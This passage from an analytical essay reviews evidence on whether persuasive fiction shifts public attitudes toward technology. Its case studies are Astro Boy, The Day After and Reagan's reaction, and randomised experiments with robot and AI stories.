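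Asking people only whether they approve of computers would mix the two beliefs. The Eameses' *Information Machine* might have strengthened the first belief without changing the second. *Desk Set* attacks the second by making the electronic brain ridiculous. Lee's two scales would have been good for comparing the films, but they came more than a decade after them.

Later surveys found considerable unease about computers. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 92% of adults agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers. More than a third thought computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they took away more jobs than they created. The survey appeared in a magazine for computer enthusiasts, so these may not be national figures. About a decade after Lee's study, Australians expressed much concern about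 job losses, dehumanisation and the control computers could have over their lives.

These results do not support the idea that IBM's publicity ended the fear of unemployment. They also do not prove that the publicity failed, because unease might have been greater without it. Comparing the 1970 results with the Australian survey does not show that attitudes worsened, because the country, the decade and the questions all differ. More people had also encountered computers at work by the time of the Australian survey, so some of their concern may have come from experience.

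### *Astro Boy* and Japanese robots

Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, about a kind-hearted boy robot, began in 1952 and became a television series in 1963. People often credit it with making Japan fond of robots. Its popularity doesn't show that Tezuka was trying to change anyone's attitude, so it may not count as persuasive fiction. The claim about its effect is also true only if Japanese people like robots more than other people do and *Astro Boy* is the reason.

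Even the first part is less certain than it sounds. Vasudevan (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes toward Robots*, complained that earlier comparisons between countries tended to recruit people who had already sought out robotics. Differences between robot fans in two countries may not hold for the general population.

MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) compared attitudes toward robots among staff at a Japanese and an American university in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* They used ordinary questions and implicit measures, which time how quickly people sort words and pictures together. If someone sorts faster when robots share a category with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, the researchers infer an unfavourable association. The Japanese staff reported far more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots.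 The American staff said people were more threatening than robots, yet both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that the similarity between the groups suggested explanations other than attitudes for Japan's many robots.

University staff are not a national sample, and people might quickly associate robots with weapons only because they have seen *The Terminator*. But the study makes it hard to treat the number of robots in a country as a measure of how much people there like them, since a labour shortage can also lead factories to install robots.

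A later study, *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, did find a difference. Its two experiments had 669 Japanese and Dutch participants in total. On a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots, the Japanese participants were more favourable than the Dutch. On the implicit test, both groups moderately preferred humans, and the study found no evidence of a difference between the countries. The questionnaire result is some support for the idea that Japanese people are fonder of robots, but people in the two countries may also use questionnaires differently. The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, which measures fear of humanlike robots, began with open-ended questions to people in both Britain and Japan in an attempt to reduce that problem.

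Even if the difference is real, comparing two countries cannot show what caused it, because Japan and the Netherlands differ in their industries, religions, schools and labour markets as well as in their comics. Adding more countries would help only if some of them resembled Japan in everything except its robot stories. Existing attitudes could also have made the comics popular, because a public that already liked machines would buy more comics about a lovable one. American children had friendly robots in their stories too, including Asimov's Robbie, so anyone who attributes the difference to fiction has to explain why those stories had less effect.

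A comparison within Japan would be more convincing. Researchers could have chosen children who were the same age in 1963, some from towns that received the television series and some from towns that did not yet receive it. They could have asked the children about robots before the first broadcast and again as adults. The towns with television would probably have been richer and closer to the factories, so the researchers would have had to match the towns carefully.

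## The Day After, its viewers and President Reagan

On Sunday 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Nearly all its viewers watched that evening, and weeks of publicity had given researchers time to prepare their questions, which nobody had done for Disney's film or *The China Syndrome*. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of psychological research, Fiske (1986) mentions scores of studies of the broadcast.

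### What the makers wanted

Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea for *The Day After* after seeing *The China Syndrome*. According to Overpeck's *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (2012), a history of the film's reception, the filmmakers called it apolitical, a "public service announcement" that would show ordinary Americans what a nuclear war would do to them. They had commercial reasons to say so, because advertisers disliked controversy. The filmmakers turned down the Department of Defense's help when it insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war, but they also dropped a reference to new American missiles in Europe.

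The director, Nicholas Meyer, became franker as the broadcast approached, telling journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Officials in Reagan's administration had been arguing that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. One of them recommended digging a hole and covering it with a door and some earth. The screenwriter, Edward Hume, had worked from books by opponents of nuclear weapons and from government studies of the damage the weapons would do. ABC handed out his reading list with its press release, so the makers' aim is better documented than Asimov's.

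The makers of *The Day After* wanted people to dread nuclear war, but they did not recommend a policy. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a thesis on American media coverage of nuclear war in autumn 1983, quotes the film's closing message, which expresses the hope that the images will inspire nations and their leaders to prevent such a day but does not suggest how.

The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, used the film to promote its cause. Its members obtained copies in advance, organised viewing parties and wrote discussion guides. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The film can therefore be judged by whether it made nuclear war more real and more terrible to viewers, which was Meyer's aim, and by whether it also changed their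 minds about policy, as the campaigners needed.

### What people saw

For about an hour, the film follows people around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence. A surgeon worries about his family, and a farmer's daughter is about to get married. News reports of a crisis in Germany play in the background. American missiles then rise from silos in the fields, and everyone understands that Soviet missiles will arrive in about half an hour. The attack lasts roughly three minutes on screen. In the last hour, the survivors lose their hair, crowd into a hospital that cannot help them, and shoot one another for food and shelter. Officials tell the farmers to scrape off the poisoned topsoil and plant again, and the farmers scoff. The dying surgeon finds a stranger camping in the ruins of his house, shouts at him, and then weeps in his arms.

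About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, and 62% of the televisions in use that evening were tuned to it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at more than 80 million. Either number would make it one of the largest audiences any persuasive fiction has reached in a single evening.

### Opinions about policy

Crossen and colleagues telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. They found no shift in opinions about armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign that the film had mobilised a new movement. The one surprise was a change in Reagan's favour, which they called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, probably part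 of the same research, in which support for the freeze movement was the same before and after the film.

Fiske lists 14 papers on *The Day After* that found no effect on opinions about nuclear policy. The researchers questioned national samples, local samples and classes of students, from minutes to months after the broadcast. Because studies with such different designs agree, a large effect on policy opinions is very unlikely, though those with small samples of students could easily have missed a change of two or three points.

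Some of the people the campaigners hoped to convert already agreed with them. In surveys from the early 1980s, 77% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze that bound both countries, so support had little room to grow. Fiske also points out that the film did not deal with policy. A viewer who came away horrified by nuclear war could still believe either that a freeze would prevent it or that only a strong arsenal would.

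A television news programme followed two families with opposite opinions, the Bartons and the Levys. Both thought the film argued for disarmament. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people. The Levys called it propaganda, and Gene Levy said it had not changed his opinion. Neither family could name a scene that supported its view. Unlike the admirers of Archie Bunker, who had missed the joke, the Levys understood the film's message and rejected it.

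In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series with the opposite politics, about a Soviet occupation of the United States. The occupying troops travel under a United Nations flag. William Adams, one of the researchers behind the 1983 telephone surveys, questioned people before and after the series. The think tank EPPC (1987) reports that 49% said beforehand that the United Nations was doing a good job, and 50% said so afterwards.

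### Fear, helplessness and the intention to act

The film did change what people imagined. In two studies that Fiske reviews, people became considerably more pessimistic after the film about food supplies, medical care, their own chances of survival and whether anyone could rebuild the country. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. By Meyer's standard this was a success, at least for a while. The extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks, and one study found that the emotional effect lasted at least two weeks.

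In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) report a household survey they carried out two weeks before the broadcast and repeated with the same people afterwards. In the second survey, respondents thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving it lower and had less desire to survive it. They also felt less able to do anything to prevent it, yet were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. That increase was strongest among those who had watched the film.

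It is odd for people to feel both more helpless and more inclined to act. Perhaps some viewers gave up while others decided to join a group. Or perhaps people who had just seen Kansas City destroyed found it hard to tell an interviewer that they intended to do nothing. Some viewers did telephone anti-nuclear organisations, but Fiske says that they mostly wanted information and that few went on to protest.

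Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. The researchers think the controversy surrounding the film contributed to its impact. As with the St Lucian radio serial *Apwe Plezi*, subtracting the change among non-viewers from the change among viewers would therefore understate the film's effect.

In the third study, *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war, because it would frighten them without offering a way to remove the threat. The study tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favourable to nuclear warfare. The proposed explanation is that the publicity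 made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, but they imagined something less awful than the film showed.

This is possible, but one classroom study is not enough to make it convincing. Students who skip a film that the whole country is discussing may differ from those who watch it, and 63 is a small group. Most other studies of the film did not find the same pattern. Non-viewers in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey also thought more about nuclear war and became more hopeless about it, which is hard to reconcile with finding it more acceptable.

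### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers asked. Those who asked about arms control and defence spending found no change, while those who asked about fear, survival and intentions found a good deal. Schofield and Pavelchak said that, for this reason, reports of the opinion polls had given a misleading impression. The findings contradict each other only on whether the film changed people's sense that they could influence questions of war and peace. Fiske concludes that it did not, while Schofield and Pavelchak found that this sense declined. The questions may have been worded differently, or a decline in one survey may have been obscured by the results of many others.

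The measured effect also depends on the date of the first interview. In a hypothetical case, 30% of people feel hopeless about nuclear war two weeks before the broadcast. Magazine covers and warnings from psychiatrists raise the figure to 38% by the evening of the broadcast, and the film then raises it to 40%. A survey that first interviews people just before the film will find a rise of 2 points, while one that began two weeks earlier will find a rise of 10. Both results are correct, but the larger one also includes the effects of the publicity and everything else that happened in those two weeks.

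A survey that covers the whole month cannot separate the influence of Meyer's film from that of other events, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter. On 30 October a Sunday newspaper supplement had printed his argument that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. He was still promoting the theory in November, and he repeated it on ABC in the discussion after the film.

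Starting the comparison even earlier would have made the film look still more powerful. Powell found that pollsters for *Time* magazine had asked an identically worded question about worries several times.

| Survey ended | Worried "a lot" about nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 27 June 1983 | 51% |
| 22 September 1983 | 59% |
| 8 December 1983 | 60% |

The September survey shows that 8 points of the 9-point rise between June and December came before the broadcast, so the film could not have caused them. The probable cause was a Soviet fighter's shooting down of a Korean airliner on 1 September. However, the survey question could not detect even a large increase in worry after September among people who already worried a lot.

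The publicity may also have affected what viewers felt while they watched. Psychiatrists had advised people not to see the film alone, and Fiske describes an experiment in which expecting to be upset probably made the film more upsetting. But the telephone lines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet. One operator in the Washington area said they had expected a panic but found people thoughtful instead.

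A study of an older film suggests that the commotion around *The Day After* was not essential to this pattern. In the 1970 study, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the bombing of the two cities, made viewers more anxious and less willing to survive a nuclear war but did not change their opinions about policy. Thirteen years later, *The Day After* had much the same effects on a far larger audience.

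### The White House response

The White House's response to the film helps explain the change in Reagan's favour. On 3 November Hopkins (1983), who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, sent the president's counsellor Edwin Meese a memorandum about *The Day After*. He had just seen the film and thought it could have a significant effect on public opinion. He advised that the administration's supporters should not complain about the clumsy dialogue, the politics or ABC's decision to show it, but should agree that nuclear war would be horrible and turn the argument to how to prevent it. He enclosed a draft five-minute address for Reagan to give immediately before the film, in which Reagan would point out that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze.

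Hopkins's proposal was clever because a frightened viewer could accept every scene of the film and still conclude that the president's policy was right. Powell describes a wider plan from the following week, with talking points for officials and friendly columnists, and a guide to help military commanders answer questions. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC as soon as the film ended. He called it a vivid portrayal of why nuclear war was unacceptable, and said that preventing one had been American policy for decades.

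People who answered the second round of telephone interviews late that evening could have heard Shultz before they gave their opinion of Reagan, so the results may reflect his influence as well as the film's. The two rounds may also have reached different sorts of people, since not everyone is willing to talk to a pollster at that hour. Still, Overpeck mentions a poll in *Time* that found a similar rise in support for Reagan's nuclear policies among people who had watched the film. The audience probably did move slightly towards the president, but it is unclear whether the film or the official response caused this.

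The White House collected its own evidence, which is almost worthless. The forms in the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983) gave volunteers a script for callers that evening. Volunteers were to thank each caller, say that nothing was more important to the president than his work to prevent nuclear war, and then ask whether he was on the right track in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. The form had spaces for callers who supported the president's efforts and callers who opposed the president, but none for callers who simply wanted a nuclear freeze.

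### What Reagan wrote

Reagan had already seen the film. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 that he had run a tape of it that morning at Camp David, and that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had not sold any of the film's 25 advertising spots and that he could see why. He could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

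People who tell the story often leave out the deterrent, an arsenal large enough to make an enemy afraid to attack. Maintaining one was already Reagan's policy. The entry is excellent evidence that the film upset him, because he wrote it the same day and had no reason to flatter its makers. It is equally good evidence that he first concluded he should continue that policy.

Reagan's opinion of the film had hardened by 18 November. In his diary that day he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration was going to "take it over" and say that it showed why its policies must continue. He also made a new point, that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He and Shultz had discussed a small group of experts who could help set up channels to Moscow. Later that day his defence secretary and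 his senior general briefed him on the full plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he found "a most sobering experience".

In *'The Day After'*, Craig (2023) argues that the film helped cause a stark reversal in Reagan's policy. Craig, who has written a book on the subject, points out that by early 1984 the president's speeches had become much more conciliatory and that summits and disarmament followed. Craig also quotes Reagan comparing the military briefing with the events of the film. Reagan's diary entry for the day of the briefing does not include that comparison, so he may have made it only later.

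Reagan wrote about the film again in his memoirs. In Overpeck's summary, it persuaded him that nobody could win a nuclear war, and when he realised that some officers on both sides thought otherwise, he ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down missiles in flight. His memoirs are weaker evidence than his diary, because he wrote them after leaving office, when he knew how events had turned out and wanted readers to think well of his part in them. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. He still insisted on sending new American missiles to Europe, and more than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed arms talks.

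### The treaty and its other causes

In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Mental Floss reports longstanding speculation that *The Day After* helped bring about the treaty. Lowry goes further in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, saying that the film almost surely hastened the end of the Cold War.

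The film can't have given Reagan the central idea of the treaty, which came four years after the broadcast. In a draft address written before the broadcast, Hopkins reminded viewers that the administration had already proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles of this kind from Europe and that the Soviets had refused. The film might have made Reagan want an agreement more, but by 1987 the Soviets also had a new leader who was willing to sign one.

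Even the change of tone in early 1984 has too many possible causes to attribute it confidently to the film. The autumn of 1983 included the downing of the Korean airliner, a bombing that killed many American marines in Lebanon, the invasion of Grenada and the briefing on nuclear war. In early November the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for an attack, which would help explain Reagan's thoughts about Soviet paranoia if he had heard about it by the 18th. Craig lists most of these events himself. He also says Reagan was privately a nuclear abolitionist before he saw the film, in which case it may have strengthened a conviction rather than created one.

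We can't know what Reagan would have done if he hadn't watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David in 1983. His diary helps a little, because it dates his reactions and rules out some accounts, such as an instant conversion to disarmament. A note from an arms control meeting in which he cited the film as a reason for a particular decision would be much stronger evidence. It would also help to know how often films affected him without any change in policy. His diary entry for the day of the broadcast doesn't mention *The Day After*, but it does record that he watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood* that afternoon. Nobody asks whether *Robin Hood* influenced American foreign policy, probably because no treaty happened to fit its plot.

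The flat polls do not refute Craig, whose argument depends on one viewer rather than on the public.

 

The people who hoped to influence Reagan through the film also could not control what he concluded from it. He later said it made him want faster work on missile defence, a programme that many freeze campaigners were trying to stop.

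## Controlled experiments with readers and viewers

Most studies of *The Day After* had to compare people who chose to watch it with people who did not. Researchers had the same difficulty 40 years later with Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who directed the building of the atomic bomb. Etienne and colleagues surveyed Italians before and after the film's release and found that younger people, men and the better educated were more likely to have seen it. After adjusting for the differences they had measured, they found that the film had probably increased support for nuclear arms control, but had not made people more opposed to using nuclear weapons. Differences they had not measured could still have affected these results.

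An experiment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets the story.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose a computer randomly assigns half of 400 volunteers to watch a film about a friendly robot and the other half, the control group, to watch a film about something else. The two groups will have roughly equal numbers of engineers, nervous people and people who were about to change their minds anyway. They will also be roughly alike in traits that nobody thought to measure. The control group's answers therefore show roughly what the robot film's viewers would have said without seeing it, which opinion polls can't show.

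Chance can still put more robot enthusiasts in one group, but statisticians can estimate how large a difference this is likely to make. They usually express the difference between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. With 200 people in each group, chance alone will seldom produce a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. With 25 in each group, that figure rises to about 0.55, so a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

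### How a story is supposed to persuade

The usual theory is that stories can persuade because people absorbed in them are less likely to argue back. Someone who reads a leaflet saying that care robots are safe knows it is meant to persuade and can think of objections, such as that the manufacturer would say so anyway. Psychologists call this counter-arguing. Someone absorbed in a story about an old man and his robot is busy following the plot and may never think of objections. This absorption is called transportation, and researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally".

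*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways stories might persuade. People may watch an entertaining programme whose message they would otherwise avoid. Disney's Wednesday evening audience, for example, probably included many people who would not have attended a lecture on reactors. Viewers may also copy characters who do well.

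More absorbed readers tend to be more persuaded, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that absorption causes persuasion. Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, surveyed 2,045 people to see whether deep immersion in a climate satire predicted their attitudes to climate change. People who already worry about the climate may become absorbed more easily in a film that matches their views. A better test would vary absorption directly, for instance by interrupting some readers every few minutes, and measure whether they were harder to persuade.

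### The size of the effect

Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. They found that exposure to a story correlated with agreement with it at 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour. The figure for attitudes comes from 40 comparisons with 7,132 people, but the figure for behaviour comes from only five comparisons.

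A correlation of 0.19 is easier to understand with an invented group of 200 people, half of whom read a story in favour of robots. For two equal groups, it corresponds to a gap of 2 × 0.19 ÷ √(1 − 0.19²), or about 0.39 standard deviations, between the average attitudes of readers and non-readers. If 50 of the 100 readers would have been favourable to robots without the story, and attitudes follow the usual bell-shaped curve, a shift of that size raises the number to 65. Reading the story still explains only 0.19², or under 4%, of the variation in attitudes among the 200, so most of their disagreement about robots has other causes.

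Other meta-analyses give smaller figures. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies and found a correlation of only 0.063. Audio and video stories had significant effects and printed ones did not, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change attitudes with printed stories, as Asimov tried to do. Rahmani and colleagues, who covered film, television and radio but not print, combined 77 randomised comparisons involving 24,380 participants. Attitudes moved by 0.28 standard deviations in the 63 comparisons that tested a story against either no message or an unrelated one. The table converts these results in the same way as the example.

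| Estimate | Effect in standard deviations | Favourable people per 100, if 50 would have been without the story |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard, attitudes | 0.39 | 65 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, attitudes | 0.28 | 61 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, laboratory studies, all outcomes | 0.32 | 63 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, field studies, all outcomes | 0.11 | 54 |
| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, all outcomes | 0.13 | 55 |

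The field studies are probably the best guide to the effect a sponsor would get, because they took place in more natural conditions. In a laboratory, people watch the whole film with nothing else to do, then answer questions about it for the person who showed it to them. The average effect in the field studies is uncertain enough that it could be zero.

Effects of this size would be hard to detect in a national poll. If a film wins over 4 viewers in 100 and 40% of the public sees it, national approval rises by less than 2 points, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. So the lack of change in polls after *The Day After* is compatible with a small effect on its viewers.

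Whether a story persuades better than a plain argument is less clear. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 experimental comparisons between stories and non-narrative messages with the same information. The stories did better by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. In another set of 14 studies, which measured people immediately and again later, stories had an advantage for attitudes and intentions but not for beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of a story may be that more people, and different people, are willing to watch it. None of the experiments comparing the two kinds of message tested this, because none gave participants a choice.

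It is also unclear how far these averages apply to technology. Of the 63 comparisons between a story and either no message or an unrelated one, 28 concerned health and 22 concerned stigma against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. The effects on stigma seemed larger, perhaps because stories let people see things from someone else's point of view. If so, a story might improve attitudes toward robots by making readers feel sorry for one like Robbie, but it is harder to see how this would work for nuclear reactors.

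### Stories about robots

*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) came close to testing what Asimov hoped for. Before 75 people met Telenoid, a humanlike robot, some read a short story about it, some read a leaflet with no story and some read nothing. The researchers were studying the "uncanny valley", the idea that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a close but imperfect resemblance makes them creepy.

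According to OnFiction (2015), the people who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the others did. If the story had worked only by telling people what Telenoid was, the leaflet should have worked too.

But if the three groups were equal in size, each had only 25 people, and a difference between any two would have needed to be about 0.55 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. That is twice the average effect on attitudes that Rahmani and colleagues found. Either this story was unusually effective or chance made the difference look bigger than it was. Finding one robot less eerie shortly after reading about it also doesn't mean that someone would want one at home.

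Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, tested whether watching a whole film affected how much people wanted a robot. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which journalists investigate a man who says he can build a time machine. The films were similar in length and had the same rating on a film website, and students found them equally absorbing.

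Immediately after watching *Robot and Frank*, students had a clearer idea than the control group of what a care robot could do for elderly people, by a full point on a five-point scale. About two weeks later, the difference was still 0.97 points. Their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher than the control group's at first and 0.12 points higher later, and neither difference was statistically significant.

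Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of a technology. They argue that the effect was indirect: the film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own lives and principles, and those students were more willing to use one. The data are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment randomly assigned only the film, not how well students felt robots fitted their lives and principles. Students who felt that robots fitted well would probably have been willing to use one whatever film they watched. The questions about fit and willingness are also so similar that they may partly measure the same thing.

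The lack of an overall effect doesn't show that the film failed either. Its effect on willingness could have been anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. Reliably detecting an average-sized effect would take around 200 people per group, and this experiment had fewer than 30. Appel and colleagues also suggest that understanding a technology better may put some people off it. That seems plausible for a student who had never imagined being old and looked after by a machine.

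Surveys have produced more favorable results than these experiments. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* describes two surveys from 2010, one at a London cinema event, in which people who had seen more robot films were more positive about robots. Viewers of *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E* were especially positive. As with the survey of older adults, the reason may be that people who like robots go to films about them.

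### Killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting films such as *The Terminator*. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether this works, and describe the results in Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

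Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made them even more opposed. The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is only a correlation. The reminder's effect on enthusiasts is better evidence of causation because the reminder was randomly assigned, but an effect that appears in only one part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke.

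Young and Carpenter's experiment tested whether mentioning films that people already know changes their answers on the same day. Young and Carpenter suggest that films about evil machines may have little effect on most people's views, but the experiment can't show this because nobody in it watched a film. *The Terminator* could have shaped everyone's opinion of military robots years earlier, and a reminder would then have no further effect. The results do indicate that the label "killer robots" probably isn't why people support the campaigners.

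Factual information seems to have more effect. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced support for the weapons in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

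The campaign has its own film, *Slaughterbots*, in which terrorists get hold of tiny drones that fly up to people and kill them with an explosive charge. Cussins (2017) reports in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that a coalition of AI researchers and advocacy organisations released it to call for a ban on such weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell presented it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva and appears at the end of the film to warn that time is running out.

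A critique published by the American think tank CNAS (2017) called *Slaughterbots* effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument. The evidence for its effectiveness was more than two million views and dozens of news stories, the same sort of evidence that General Electric's film producer had used in his advertisements. No randomised test of the film seems to exist, though it would be easy to test because it is short and free online.

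### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently run several experiments on what people read and watch about AI and robots, but it is still hard to find one that gives people a work of fiction about AI and then measures their attitudes to AI. The closest experiments each lack some part of this design.

*Anti Robot Speciesism (2025)* used videos to change whether people believed robots could have conscious minds. Those who came to believe it expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots, and were more interested in having a robot as a companion. They also thought better of companies that employed robots. They were more likely to choose a pro-robot organisation for a donation, which is useful evidence because it is an action rather than just a stated opinion.

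The videos made robots seem more of a threat to what makes humans distinctive, and no less of a threat to jobs or human safety. So viewers became fonder of robots but kept their practical worries, as some of Asimov's readers may have done. If stories work like these videos, giving a robot an inner life, as Binder did to make his robot likeable, could win affection for robots without easing worries about jobs.

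*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two larger experiments in which participants wrote about their future lives as if a particular policy or disaster had come about, while an AI system suggested how to continue. The system mostly supplied concrete details, and the participants supplied the feelings and the first-person point of view. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the other, with 894, was about cyberattacks on satellites. The researchers had published their plans in advance, so they could not choose the most favorable analysis afterwards.

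Other participants either read a short expert-written scenario on the same topic or wrote with the system about something unrelated. The figures are differences in policy attitudes, measured in standard deviations.

| Topic | Own story compared with expert's scenario | Own story compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 0.54 | 0.67 |

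An effect of 0.67 is very large for this kind of research. By the earlier conversion, it would raise the number of supporters from 50 in 100 to 75. The two columns also allow a rough estimate of the effect of the expert's scenario. On satellites, its readers ended up about 0.13 standard deviations more supportive than people who had written about something else. On science funding, they were about 0.06 standard deviations less supportive, which is close to no difference. The expert's scenario, a finished text written by a professional, most resembles what a sponsor would commission, and it had little effect in either experiment.

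The experiments' results may differ because of their topics. Most people have heard arguments about government spending on science, but few probably had a firm opinion about satellite security before the experiment. If this is the reason, stories about a technology will change attitudes most while the technology is unfamiliar. Disney's film and *Desk Set* came out when hardly anyone had seen a reactor or a computer, so today's experiments could underestimate their effect. People may also have changed their views more on satellites because they had persuaded themselves, which television viewers would not do.

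*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI? (2026)* studies whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views. Although it doesn't study fiction, its design includes a precaution worth copying. Participants answer questions before and after reading a briefing packet, and one group's packet openly emphasizes the risks of AI. If even that packet changed nothing, the researchers would know that one sitting was too short or their questions too blunt to detect a change. Without such a check, an experimenter who finds that a story had no effect can't tell whether the story failed to change attitudes or the questionnaire failed to detect the change.

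Researchers can also run experiments with engineers and legislators. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four passages, assigned at random. The passages included a warning by Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a magazine article that avoided discussing catastrophe. All four are non-fiction, but researchers could add a short story without changing anything else. The results would be better evidence about engineers than Engelberger's memories, though they could not show whether a story read at fifteen leads to a career.

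LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes research that two AI policy specialists at Purdue University carried out on US state legislators in late 2021. They concluded that stories about AI's effects on society mattered as much to legislators as expert information. This supports the Royal Society's view that stories can reach politicians directly, though expert information reached them equally well.

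### Stories that backfired

*Diversity Training With Robots* reports an experiment in which 55 people saw a picture of a small robot called NAO and wrote a story about its everyday life. The researchers told 18 of them to put themselves in the robot's position. Doing this often makes people kinder towards other groups of humans, but it made these writers more negative about robots, possibly because they tried to think like NAO and found nothing to sympathise with. Another 20, who were told to avoid stereotypes about robots, became less negative. These groups are very small, and writing a story is different from reading one. Still, imagining a robot's inner life evidently doesn't always improve attitudes, although the videos about conscious robots suggest that it sometimes does.

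A story can also change something its author did not have in mind. In *It's the end of the world and they know it*, Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments on dystopian fiction, such as *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government. The stories made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence, but Jones and Paris found no sign of the loss of trust in politics that many critics would expect. If they had asked only about trust, they would have concluded that the fiction had no effect. Most of the robot experiments measured a few attitudes that the researchers expected to change, so they could have missed such a side effect.

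### Effects that fade, and some that grow

Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations immediately after the story and 0.20 between a week and two years later. The difference is not statistically significant, but the two averages come mostly from different studies of different stories. Studies that measured people after a year often used a whole radio series, while those that measured them immediately may have used a short clip. Studies that measured the same people twice are better evidence of whether effects last. In almost all of them the effect declined, though in some it was still there after more than a year.

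A few effects seem to grow instead. Appel and Richter (2007) reported that the persuasive effects of fictional stories increased over time. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a claim because they know the story is made up, but later remember the claim and forget where it came from. By contrast, the effect of *Robot and Frank* on students' understanding was almost the same after two weeks.

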